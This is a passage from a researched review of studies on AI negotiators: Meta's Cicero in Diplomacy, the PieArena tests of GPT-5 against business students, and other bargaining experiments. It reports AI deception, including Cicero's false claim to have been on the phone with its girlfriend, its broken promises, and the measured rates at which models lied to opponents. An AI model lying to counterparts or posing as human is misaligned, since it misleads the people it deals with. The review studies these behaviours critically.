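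Meta's description is more accurate about how Cicero chose its words. The 2017 Facebook bot chose among its drafts by the points they earned in simulation, which could favour a feint. Cicero started from a move it intended to make and wrote a message to match. Its score filter could still favour a false message that had passed the other checks, but the filter only removed the lowest-scoring drafts, and Cicero picked at random from the rest. The planner also did not weigh the long-term value of an ally's trust. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, so it could not plan to build up trust over several turns before a betrayal, as a person might.

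Cicero's most quoted lie was about its personal life. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The team had blocked about 100 words and phrases to stop the language model from inventing personal details, but this message got through. The lie was not part of Cicero's plan, because the intent contained only moves. It still gave the player false evidence that Cicero was human, in an experiment that depended on players believing this. The language model also wrote Cicero's explanation to Russia. Bakhtin and colleagues note that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions, so that explanation is weak evidence about why it attacked.

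In Meta's paper, Bakhtin and colleagues reported that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, so *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is slightly unfair in complaining that the paper mentioned no misbehaviour. But Bakhtin and colleagues published no count of broken promises, and Park and colleagues' examples do not show how common they were.

### Did it win by talking?

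Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, counted lies in a new experiment. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums for 24 games and paid them at least 70 dollars per three-hour game. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. This time the players knew that a bot was taking part. They guessed who was human and marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they believed to be lies.

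Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if it had been exactly as good as the people. With equal skill, it would have won 20 or more games in only about one in a hundred such experiments. On average, Cicero also ended with more supply centres than people did when playing the same country, for all seven countries. The gap was widest for Austria (7.9 centres to 1.0) and narrowest for Italy (4.1 to 3.9).

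Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero to find out how much its messages contributed. Three of the copies could send messages. Depending on the game, they wrote normally, discussed only moves, or sent random messages from old games. Neither kind of real message did significantly better than random ones. The better of the two added 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

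These games show that Cicero gained little by talking to copies of itself, but the result may not hold for talks with people. In Bakhtin and colleagues' earlier simulations, sending more messages to Cicero agents hardly affected the results, but even silent agents that planned their moves well did badly against agents that imitated people. In the 2022 league, Cicero's moves after the talks were better coordinated with other players' moves than its plans before the talks had been, although pairs of people coordinated better still. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which people would play against a Cicero that could only discuss moves.

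To measure persuasion, the researchers had players enter their planned moves before the talks began. They counted a suggestion as successful persuasion if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it. To measure broken promises, they used a language parser to translate each message into moves and checked whether the sender made them.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken promise | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
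|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, because they broke promises more often, and about twice as good at persuading other people. The evidence on deception is thin. The program flagged only 53 messages from Cicero to people and 35 from people to each other, and only about half of the flagged messages contained a broken promise. It also missed false promises of alliance, which people often made, because these name no particular move.

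The persuasion measure was more accurate, but it can't show whether Cicero argued badly or people didn't want to listen to a bot. The players were fairly good at spotting it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their guesses scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. They also trusted it less, marking 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from people, although Cicero broke fewer promises. In the survey afterwards, 45 per cent agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17 per cent agreed that the AI players had. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, human players labelled "AI" got worse deals, which suggests that the label alone could have caused some of this distrust.

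People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that, of all the messages people sent, 3.7 per cent were deliberate lies to Cicero and 0.6 per cent were lies to other people. But people lied in about 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2.0 per cent of their messages to each other. They were therefore between two and three times as likely to lie in a message to Cicero, rather than the six times implied by the published figures. The researchers suggest that this was because people expected Cicero not to hold grudges.

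Some of the people dropped sincere promises, as Meta's team said Cicero did. One player, as France, agreed to keep Burgundy free of troops, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. In a sample of messages from four games, experts identified 16 lies, only three of which the senders had marked as lies. If dropping a sincere promise counts as deception by Cicero, it should also count as deception by people, who did it at least as often in these games.

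None of this shows how many points Cicero gained from the promises it broke. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped it win overwhelmingly in the game where it betrayed England, but they did not compare it with an honest version. Correcting Wongkamjan and colleagues' count for the program's errors leaves roughly 40 broken promises to people across 24 games, or fewer than two per game. That seems too few to explain 20 wins, though a single well-timed betrayal can decide a game of Diplomacy.

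Cicero's scores against people could be compared with those of agents that can't gain by breaking agreements because they have to keep them. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, from which Wongkamjan and colleagues took the idea of a broken commitment, describes a protocol that lets Diplomacy agents agree on joint plans as binding contracts. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a tool that flags proposals likely to be deceptive, using the part of Cicero that estimates what moves are worth. A player could use it to check an offer before accepting.

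## GPT-5 against trained business students

Unlike Cicero's planner, which worked only for Diplomacy, a general-purpose language model can bargain over almost anything from written instructions. For their *PieArena* benchmark, Zhu and colleagues, based mainly at Yale, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) against business students. GPT-5 took about 60 per cent of the pie from students who were selling it a property. In a job negotiation over several terms, students did slightly better than GPT-5, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The property result is limited as evidence of GPT-5's skill because it was always the buyer and nobody measured how human buyers do in the same sale.

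### Two exercises at the end of a negotiation course

The students had just finished a semester of negotiation training at one business school. They could write a short reflection for the same credit instead of taking part, so the trials may have attracted people who like haggling or are curious about chatbots. Fewer than half of the students in the analysis listed an MBA as their programme (28 of 68 in the property sale and 18 of 40 in the job negotiation). Most of the rest were in other business programmes.

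The students negotiated the property sale in class, during the final lecture. The buyer had a particular reason to want the property, such as completing a larger plot, and a maximum price. The seller wanted to simplify their holdings and had a minimum price. The pie, which is the difference between these two limits, was 200,000 dollars.

In the job negotiation, a recruiter and a candidate had to settle seven terms that they valued differently, including salary, bonuses, start date, location and benefits. Students did this exercise at home as a final assignment, after a lesson on how to approach this kind of negotiation. They could have taken as long as they liked or asked another chatbot for advice, and Zhu and colleagues do not report whether any did.

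Both exercises ran on a website where students read their private instructions and exchanged free-text messages with GPT-5 for six rounds. To close a deal, one side had to send a full list of terms and the other had to confirm the same list. If the list did not match what the other side had understood, the session ended without a deal. Each student got one attempt.

### Plain and scaffolded agents

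Zhu and colleagues used two versions of GPT-5. The plain version received its instructions and the conversation so far, then wrote the next message. The scaffolded version first wrote private notes in two steps. The researchers based this routine on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on shared intentionality, the human capacity to pursue joint goals while keeping track of what a partner wants.

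In the first step, state tracking, the model lists each side's latest offer on every issue, the best complete package the other side has proposed so far, and the points on which the other side has given way or resisted. It also rates how much the other side cares about each issue and labels each rating as stated or a guess. In a job negotiation, the model might note that the candidate cares a lot about location (stated) and little about the start date (a guess).

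In the second step, planning, the model uses its notes to set a goal for the next message, choose its tactics and draft an offer. Its instructions are to open ambitiously, trade away issues that matter little to it but a lot to the other side, hold the other side to its earlier offers, and change its approach if the last message got nowhere. According to MIT Sloan, the agent with the best overall results in the MIT competition worked similarly, thinking through goals, trade-offs and the other side's priorities before making offers.

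The first step's instructions forbid the model from inventing facts, but this rule covers only its private notes. Neither step's instructions forbid false statements to the other side.

### The property sale

Students and GPT-5 completed 89 sessions, 82 of which ended in a deal. The researchers randomly drew 68 of these deals so that each version of GPT-5 appeared equally often and each side spoke first in half of them.

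| GPT-5 version | Sessions | Students' average surplus | GPT-5's average surplus | GPT-5's pie share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34 | $83,721 | $116,279 | 58.1% |
| Scaffolded | 34 | $75,176 | $124,824 | 62.4% |
| Both | 68 | $79,449 | $120,551 | 60.3% |

GPT-5's lead was statistically significant in both versions. The scaffold added about $8,500 to its average surplus, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.21), so most of the lead came from the model itself.

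The results suggest that a buyer would have benefited from having GPT-5 bargain with these students, even after counting the talks that failed. If GPT-5's average surplus of $120,551 held for all 82 deals, and the seven failed talks counted as zero, it averaged about $111,000 per session. An agent that closed every deal at an even split would have earned $100,000 per session. The toughest Facebook bot, by contrast, lost so many deals that a milder bot earned more.

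The result is weaker evidence of skill because the test assumes that equally skilled negotiators would split the pie evenly. The pie is fixed at 200,000 dollars, so testing whether GPT-5 got more than the student is the same as testing whether it got more than 100,000 dollars. But buyers may normally get more than half in this exercise. GPT-5 is an average buyer if human buyers also take 60 per cent of the pie from student sellers, but a very good one if they take 50 per cent.

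Human pairs never played the sale, so we don't know which is true. The first possibility is worth taking seriously, partly because the set-up gave the buyer a special reason to want the property. A seller who doesn't know this may be happy with an ordinary market price, leaving most of the pie to the buyer.

The other reason comes from a similar exercise that Zhu and colleagues used to rank language models, in which a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job. To separate skill from role and speaking order, they estimated one side's average share of the pie as 1/(1 + e^(−*η*)), where *η* = (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) + *φ* + *γx*. Here *θ*₁ is the skill of that side's model, *θ*₂ is the skill of the other model, *φ* is the advantage of that side's role, and *γ* is the effect of speaking first, with *x* equal to 1 if that side opens and −1 if it doesn't.

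For plain models in the homeowner exercise, the estimate of *φ* was about 0.48, which implies a split of roughly 62 to 38 between equally skilled models. The estimated skill gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, was 0.46, so having the better role helped about as much as GPT-5's skill advantage.

This does not show that the property sale favored the buyer, since the exercises are different and people may not react to their roles as language models do. But the researchers could have avoided the problem by having half of the students buy, just as they split the students between the two roles in the job negotiation.

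The prize lottery may also have led the students to bargain less hard as sellers, since it rewarded a deal at any price. They had to write an analysis of their own negotiation in place of a final paper, but they could write a good analysis even if they had negotiated a bad deal.

### The job negotiation

In the job negotiation, 51 of 55 sessions ended in a deal, and the researchers analysed 40 of those deals. Students played the recruiter in half of the 40 and the candidate in the other half, and each side opened equally often. All the students faced the scaffolded version.

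Students averaged 28,388 points above their fallback, about 25 per cent more than GPT-5's 22,682. They took 53.8 per cent of the pie on average. If the two sides were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 27 per cent of the time (p = 0.27), so these results do not establish that students were better.

Results varied much more here than in the sale. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the students' share runs from 44.5 to 62.9 per cent, so the true average could be a modest loss or a comfortable win. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.465 standard deviations, which their published averages suggest is roughly 14,000 points, or a split of 64 to 36. The trial might well have missed a GPT-5 lead as large as the one in the sale.

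The researchers also computed a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about three times as likely if the two sides were equally good negotiators as if one was systematically better. They call this moderate evidence that the sides were equal, but conclude only that there is no evidence of a medium or larger difference.

Students played both roles equally often, so any advantage of being the recruiter or the candidate should largely cancel out, which makes 50 per cent a much fairer standard here than in the sale. The students roughly matched GPT-5, which was a strong opponent in this exercise. When Zhu and colleagues had 13 scaffolded models play the exercise against each other, GPT-5 ranked first, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 close behind.

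The two trials differed in too many other ways to show that people do better when there are several issues to trade. Students in the job negotiation had just had a lesson on how to handle it, worked at home, and played both roles, while those in the sale worked in class and always played the seller. Any of these differences could have helped the students in the job negotiation.

### Does GPT-5 outperform trained negotiators?

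The LessWrong post *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* announced that the team had built agents that "outperform trained Yale MBAs in negotiation". The abstract of the study's February 2026 version made the slightly more careful claim that GPT-5 "matches or outperforms trained business-school students", but also called this evidence of "AGI-level performance".

The post overstates the result. GPT-5 outperformed the students in one of two exercises, most of these students had not said they were taking an MBA, and the plain model already had most of the lead without the team's scaffold. "Matches or outperforms" fits the numbers better, as long as "matches" means that a small trial found no clear difference.

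The students are also only a stand-in for professionals. Real estate agents or recruiters, who do one type of deal for years and are paid by results, might do better than the students in these exercises, although earlier research found little difference between trained students and professional negotiators.

No student pairs played either exercise, so neither trial shows whether people did worse against GPT-5 than they would have against a classmate. If GPT-5 is good at finding trades, its partners in the job negotiation may have done better, like the student in the bicycle example.

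### Pairs of students and pairs of models

Zhu and colleagues did compare people with models at finding such trades, but in a different job negotiation. Students bargained in 23 pairs, and each of the 13 models played 20 times against a copy of itself. The researchers measured the total value each pair created as a share of the maximum possible, regardless of how the pair split it.

On average, the students created 87 per cent of the largest possible pie. Without the scaffold, three models did significantly better: GPT-5 (96 per cent), Gemini 3 Pro (95) and Grok 4 (94). Six did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 (80) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (75). With the scaffold, five models beat the students and none did significantly worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the scaffold limits how poorly models perform.

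But these averages cover only the talks that ended in a valid deal. The scaffolded Grok 3 reached one in 15 of its 20 talks, and the scaffolded Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 12. Under the benchmark's rules, a failed talk creates no pie, and counting those talks as zero changes the results considerably. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the average over valid deals and the second is the average over all 20 talks.

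| Model | Plain (deals only, all talks) | Scaffolded (deals only, all talks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96%, 91% | 97%, 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95%, 95% | 95%, 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80%, 76% | 90%, 90% |
| Grok 3 | 85%, 81% | 96%, 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75%, 75% | 86%, 52% |

Of the six models that the scaffold helped significantly on the published measure, three still create a larger pie on average when failed talks count as zero. These are Claude Opus 4.5, which gains a lot, Grok 4.1 Fast, and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lose more from failed talks than they gain from better deals. The scaffold therefore improves the deals that models make more reliably than it increases the value they create overall.

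The students' average may have the same problem, because the pairs reported their own deals and it may leave out pairs that reached no deal. GPT-5's advantage probably holds, because even with its one failed negotiation counted as zero, it created more value on average than the student pairs did in the deals they reported.

This comparison also pairs GPT-5 with a copy of itself. Two copies are likely to propose trades in the same way and interpret each other's hints correctly, while two students may not. The comparison does not show that GPT-5 and a student would create more value together than two students would, which is what matters to a person deciding whether to bargain with GPT-5.

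The researchers also tested state tracking without planning on 12 of the models. Tracking alone significantly improved the deals of three models, and the full scaffold significantly improved those of six. Models that already made excellent deals had little room to improve.

The extra notes seem to have made arithmetic harder for some weaker models. After each deal with several terms, the models had to calculate what it was worth to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this right 80 per cent of the time without the scaffold and 57 per cent with it, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions and notes overloaded it. GPT-5 was right more than 99 per cent of the time either way. The older GPT-4.1 was right only about 5 per cent of the time and sometimes accepted deals worse than its fallback.

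The 13 models were also not a random sample. The researchers started with 326 and dropped those that did not work reliably, which left 232. They then tested each one on a negotiation with no possible deal, in which the buyer of a site needed full freedom to use it and the seller would sell only if the site's current use continued. A model passed only if two copies of it walked away in all six attempts. Eighty-three models failed because their copies agreed on a deal at least once. The ranking is therefore not a reliable guide to how an arbitrary chatbot would negotiate.

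### How often the models lied

To rank the models, Zhu and colleagues had them bargain with each other in three exercises. These were the job negotiation that students had played against GPT-5, the contractor's quote, and a licence for a new invention that might not get regulatory approval. In the licence exercise, the two sides disagree about how likely approval is, so both can gain from a payment that depends on it. If the firm thinks approval has a 10 per cent chance and the inventor thinks 60 per cent, a promise of one million dollars on approval has an expected cost of 100,000 dollars to the firm and an expected value of 600,000 dollars to the inventor.

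GPT-5 then acted as the judge and counted each side's lies. The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages a model sent. One message can contain several lies, so the rate can be higher than the percentage of messages that contain a lie. The table gives the rates for plain models.

| Model | Lies per 100 messages, all exercises | Job and licence | Contractor's quote |
|---|---|---|---|
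| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33 | 31 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 23 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 23 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Grok 3 | 16 | 8 | 35 |
| Grok 4 | 11 | 7 | 21 |

At GPT-5's rate, a negotiator who sends four or five messages tells about one lie.

Twelve of the 13 models lied more often when only the price was open. OpenAI's o4-mini had the largest increase, from 6 lies per 100 messages in the multi-issue exercises to 47 in the exercise about a contractor's quote. Zhu and colleagues think this is because someone haggling over a single price can offer little except claims about costs, urgency or rival quotes, which the other side can't check. With several issues open, a negotiator can offer a trade instead. This is plausible, but only one exercise tested price-only bargaining, so something specific to the contractor scenario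 could also be responsible.

The exact rates depend heavily on the judge. Three of the eight candidate judges, including Claude Opus 4.5, correlated only weakly with the human annotators (0.21 to 0.25). Judges also rated their own company's models differently than other judges did on the same messages. GPT judges counted about 6 more lies per 100 messages in GPT models, while Grok judges counted about 8 fewer in Grok models. Because GPT-5 was the judge, the rates for OpenAI's models may be slightly too high. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because excluding judges' ratings of their own company's models moved no model by more than two places.

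Some of what the judge counted as lying may also be role-play. The instructions tell a model who it is and what it wants, but leave out most of what a real recruiter or homeowner would know. If a model fills the gap by mentioning a boss who won't approve a higher salary, the judge's rules count that as a lie, because no boss appears in its instructions. The other side would still be misled, but the same model might invent less if it were bargaining for a real person with real facts to use. Students in a role-play might embellish just as freely, and without a lie rate for people, we can't conclude that the models lie more than people do.

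### What the lies were worth

Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 deals from the job and licence exercises to test whether lying helped a negotiator get a larger share of the pie. They controlled for the exercise, the use of the scaffold and which two models were negotiating. Telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a pie share 3.23 percentage points higher.

That difference is very large, since even Gemini 3 Pro lied less than once every two messages. A more typical difference of one standard deviation, about 0.58 lies per message, was associated with about 1.9 extra percentage points. The link is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but a negotiator would hardly notice getting 51.9 per cent of the pie instead of 50. GPT-5's share in the property sale was more than 10 points above an even split, so if the same link held for price bargaining with people, lying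 on this scale would explain only a small part of its lead.

The analysis also doesn't show that lies caused the higher shares. A model may bluff more when it is already pressing hard, and the pressing may have earned the extra points.

The scaffold gives a rough test of whether lying helps, because it changed how much some models lied. In the contractor exercise, GPT-5 told 29 lies per 100 messages without the scaffold and 13 with it, and its share of the pie fell only from 63 to 60 per cent. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 38 to 62, and its share fell from 52 to 46 per cent. This isn't a clean experiment, because the scaffold changed more than honesty and every opponent had it too, but it gives no sign that a model bargaining over a price needs to lie to do well. Across all three exercises, the plain Grok 4.1 Fast ranked second with 18 lies per 100 messages, while GPT-4.1 ranked ninth with 33.

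Lying did not seem to damage a model's reputation much either. A second judge, GPT-5.2, rated each negotiator's suitability for repeat business, based on qualities such as integrity and reliability. GPT-5.2 scored highest among the plain models, closely followed by GPT-5, although GPT-5.2 was one of the most frequent liars. Unlike the judge that counted lies, the reputation judge did not have the private instructions, so, like a real opponent, it could not tell whether a rival quote existed. The people who bargained with Gratch and colleagues' lying agents could not tell either, and they too thought the agents were fair. The judge may also have been biased towards its own outputs, but GPT judges favoured GPT models by only about one point out of 100.

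Taking a large share did lower a model's reputation. In the same 3,270 deals, the side with the better reputation usually got a smaller share, and the effect was about as large as that of lying, at 1.8 points per standard deviation. An observer who sees only the conversation seems to notice hard bargaining more readily than deception.

All of these rates come from models bargaining with other models. Zhu and colleagues report no lie rates for the sessions with students, so nobody knows how often GPT-5 lied to them or whether they believed it. The website recorded every student's conversation, and both sides' instructions are known, so the same judge could count the lies on each side. In the sale, students were randomly matched with GPT-5 with or without the scaffold. If the scaffold made GPT-5 lie less to students, as it did when GPT-5 bargained with other models over a price, the scaffolded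 version's slightly better results would be evidence that GPT-5's lead didn't depend on deceiving students.

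## Studies in which language models matched or trailed people

GPT-5 tied with students in the job negotiation, one of several results that count against a general AI advantage. Most of the others come from smaller or older models and from a different kind of comparison. In these studies, researchers had people bargain with people and copies of a model bargain with each other on the same task, then compared the deals. This can show that models concede differently from people or find less value, but not which would do better if a person and a model bargained with each other.

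### Four small models and a house

*LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four small OpenAI models: GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, all from April 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations over a house. The human deals came from an earlier experiment that Mourad Heddaya, one of the researchers, ran with other colleagues.

Both sides saw the asking price of 240,000 dollars, the same description of the house and the same recent sales nearby. The seller's private minimum was 225,000 dollars and the buyer's private maximum was 235,000, which left 10,000 to divide. People split it evenly, and all four models settled at lower prices.

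| Bargainers | Median price | Buyers' rigidity | Sellers' rigidity | Invented outside offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 5% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 3% or less |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 3% or less |

The rigidity scores describe when each side made its concessions. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers, *y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), where *x* is the turn and *y* the offer. The price the offers centre on is *d*, half the total distance the negotiator moves is *b*, the pace of the move is *a*, and *c* sets its timing. The curve can describe someone who holds firm, gives way in the middle of the talks and then holds firm again. Its steep part lasts about 1.32/|*a*| turns.

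The Concession-Rigidity Index is the share of the talks that falls outside the steep part. It equals 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns. Human buyers scored 0.64 in talks that averaged 5.6 turns, so they made most of their concessions within about two turns. A score near 0 should mean that someone conceded at a steady pace throughout. A second measure, burstiness, is the pace times the distance, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It reflects how fast a negotiator moves at the steepest point.

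The index can't distinguish a buyer who concedes steadily from one who never concedes, because neither pattern has a steep part. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers scored almost 0, which the paper interprets as a sign of over-compliance. But their offers centred on $225,000, which was also their median deal, so they seem to have barely moved while the sellers came down to them. The offers also only weakly constrain the fitted curve, because a curve with four adjustable parameters can pass close to almost any five or six offers.

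Models acting as sellers scored 0.47 to 0.51 on burstiness, close to the human sellers' 0.51. Models acting as buyers behaved differently from people, mostly staying near their opening offer of 225,000 dollars, the seller's minimum. Their instructions may explain this more simply than poor judgement, which is the paper's explanation. The researchers published the buyer's prompts for a later part of the experiment, and these give 225,000 dollars as the target price. If the earlier prompts did too, the buyers were opening at the price they had been told to aim for.

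Sellers run by three of the models made a clearer mistake by often revealing their minimum price early, against their instructions. A human buyer could profit from this by offering that price, without lying or pressing hard.

Talking made little difference to the prices. When the researchers allowed only numerical offers, people still settled at $230,000 and the models between $225,000 and $228,000.

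The figures on invented outside offers are too small to show that models lie more than people. If the percentages are out of each model's 100 negotiations, o4-mini's 7 per cent and the human 3 per cent differ by about four in a hundred, which could be chance. GPT-4.1 also sorted the tactics into categories, and its labels matched those of human reviewers only moderately well. But the models invented outside offers more often when the researchers removed the description of the house and the nearby sales. This fits the idea that some of the lies in *PieArena* were attempts to fill gaps in a role-play that gave few details.

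The researchers also varied how strong each side's position was. In one version, a seller in a recession was desperate to sell, and in another, the seller had many interested buyers and could wait. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got $235,000, the buyer's maximum, while the seller in demand got only $226,300. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six versions when it had the description of the house. These results are strange, but no people played these versions and the two sides' price limits stayed the same, so it isn't clear how far the price should have moved.

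The abstract also claims that better models are not better negotiators, but tests of four small models from a nine-month period cannot establish that.

### Trading chips without talking

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, studied bargaining without conversation. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns offering some chips of one colour for some of another, and the other two accept or refuse without seeing each other's choice. If both accept, the computer picks which one makes the trade. The game ends after nine offers, and a player's surplus is the rise in the value of their chips.

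The researchers recruited 216 people on Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them a base fee plus their surplus from one of their two games. They then replayed the same 144 games with groups of three GPT-4o agents and groups of three Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, using May 2024 versions of both models. A fourth set of groups consisted of Bayesian agents, which follow a formula written for this game and contain no language model.

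No group mixed people with machines, so the two never competed directly. The researchers measured the surplus each group created as a share of the most it could have created without leaving any player worse off. A computer calculated that maximum from everyone's private values, which no player knew in full.

| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
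| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between GPT-4o and people were not statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro trailed people in all three games, and the gap was statistically significant with three and four colours. Having the models draft three possible trades and then choose one changed little.

The Bayesian agents did best because they weighed the profit from an offer against the chance that someone would accept it. In an invented example, an agent values blue chips at 90 cents each and knows nothing about the other two players' values. Its best opening offer is nine green chips for ten blue ones, which would earn it 4.50 dollars. Each of the other players should accept if they value blue chips at less than 45 cents. The chance that at least one will accept is about 63 per cent, so the offer earns about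 2.80 dollars on average. If both refuse, the agent concludes that they value blue chips at 45 cents or more and offers more next time.

This reasoning assumes that players accept any trade that leaves them better off, as the other Bayesian agents did. People sometimes refuse profitable trades that look lopsided. An agent that took such a refusal as information about their values would rule out the correct ones, and its later offers would get worse. Kraus's equilibrium agents ran into similar trouble with people, so the Bayesian agents' 73 to 80 per cent shows what they can achieve with each other but doesn't predict how they would do against people.

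GPT-4o reached about the same total as people but traded differently. In the three-colour game, people gained an average of $1.21 when someone accepted their offer, and they gave roughly one chip for each chip they received. GPT-4o gained $0.44 and gave 1.77 chips for each one it received. It also often committed its chips early and couldn't take better trades later.

GPT-4o's generosity didn't reduce its group's total, because whatever one copy gave away went to another copy, which gave something away on its own turn. In a group with people, much of that value would probably go to the people and not come back. Qian and colleagues' group totals are therefore good evidence that GPT-4o could find trades about as well as people, but not that it could do as well as people when trading with them.

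People also had one advantage, because the website showed them how much a proposed trade would change the value of their chips before they sent it. Models making an offer were given their chips and values but had to do the arithmetic themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accepted offers in the two-colour game cost it 31 cents on average, although its prompt told it never to propose a trade that lost money. Some of these losses may have come from miscalculation rather than a willingness to concede.

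Two newer but smaller models from the first half of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did worse than GPT-4o and trailed people. About 90 per cent of their offers swapped a single chip for another. In the invented example, swapping one green chip for one blue would succeed about 69 per cent of the time but earn only 40 cents. With nine offers in the game, a group that trades one chip at a time leaves most of the surplus unclaimed.

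### Getting the better of an agreeable model

In an early study from 2023, Schneider and colleagues had people haggle over a price with a language model, and some of them talked it into deals that its instructions should have ruled out. Like the sellers who revealed their minimum, an agreeable model loses because it doesn't keep to its limits, and the person needs only persistence or some familiarity with chatbots to take advantage of this.

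The Facebook bots had the opposite fault, because their training rewarded scoring points. Qian and colleagues suggest that training chatbots to be helpful rewards smooth, agreeable conversation and so teaches them to make concessions that other parties readily accept. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by comparing the same model before and after that training.

### A better-prompted model playing alongside people

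Qian's group then gave people a stronger agent in the same chip game. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (*Choose Your Agent*, 2026) built it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had just trailed people, and gave it more elaborate instructions. In simulated games, groups of these agents reached 59.5 per cent of the maximum, against 53.7 per cent for people in the earlier experiment. The paper calls this lead significant, but both averages have a margin of 2.4 points. If these margins are standard errors, the 5.8-point gap falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

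In the experiment, 243 people played three games each in groups of three. In every game, all three players had access to the same kind of AI help and could use it or ignore it on each turn. An advisor suggested an offer or a response, which the player could change. A coach commented on the player's own plan. A delegate acted for the player, who could not veto its choice. Players couldn't see whether the others were using AI.

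| Kind of help | Group surplus compared with people who had no AI | Value of an accepted trade (AI-assisted offers, unaided offers) | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 points | $3.20, $2.68 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | $2.90, $2.75 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | $3.29, $3.11 | 19% |

Groups did best when they had access to the delegate, although people preferred the advisor, often because it left them in control. The gain of 8.4 points is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help at once (p = 0.10), although the abstract uses the word "significantly".

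The comparison group is also a problem because it comes from Qian and colleagues' earlier experiment. *Choose Your Agent* describes the pay as identical, with a base fee of 10 dollars, but Qian and colleagues report a base fee of 4 dollars. The earlier players also earned a bonus from one randomly chosen game, while the new players' bonus was their average over three games. Differences in pay or in the people recruited could explain part of a gain this size.

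Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter", meaning that people with an advisor or a coach edited or ignored good suggestions. People did change about 29 per cent of the advisor's offers before sending them, and only about 30 per cent of people changed an offer after hearing from the coach. But the table doesn't fit the explanation well. Accepted offers that people made with the advisor's help were almost as numerous as the delegate's and worth almost as much. The larger difference was in the offers people made without help, which were worth 3.11 dollars in the delegate games and 2.68 in the advisor games.

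One possible reason is that people copied the bold offers they saw the delegates make, or had chips left that allowed better trades. Another, which the researchers acknowledge, is that good bargainers were more likely to refuse to hand over control, and so made more of the unaided offers in those games. In that case, results credited to the delegate would reflect the skill of people who didn't use it.

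This experiment also provides some evidence against the worry that an agent which bargains well must do so at other people's expense. In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate to make an offer ended up with 21.8 per cent of the maximum, and those who did ended up with 20.1 per cent. Players in the earlier groups without AI averaged 17.9 per cent. The agents' partners therefore appear to have done at least as well as the agents' users, and no worse than people facing only other people. However, the gain for people who didn't use the delegate was not significant, and the same doubts about self-selection apply.

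The result may depend on the game. Players could only exchange chips, so an agent had little scope to bluff, and each trade required both sides to agree. The players also didn't know which offers came from a machine, and they might have treated those offers differently if they had.

### Supply contracts and a false cost figure

In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had language models bargain with each other over supply contracts and compared the results with those of people in an earlier experiment by Andrew Davis and Kyle Hyndman. No people bargained with the models in the study. Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, an article for the warehouse-equipment company Mecalux, and report that negotiating with AI agents is more efficient than negotiation between humans alone.

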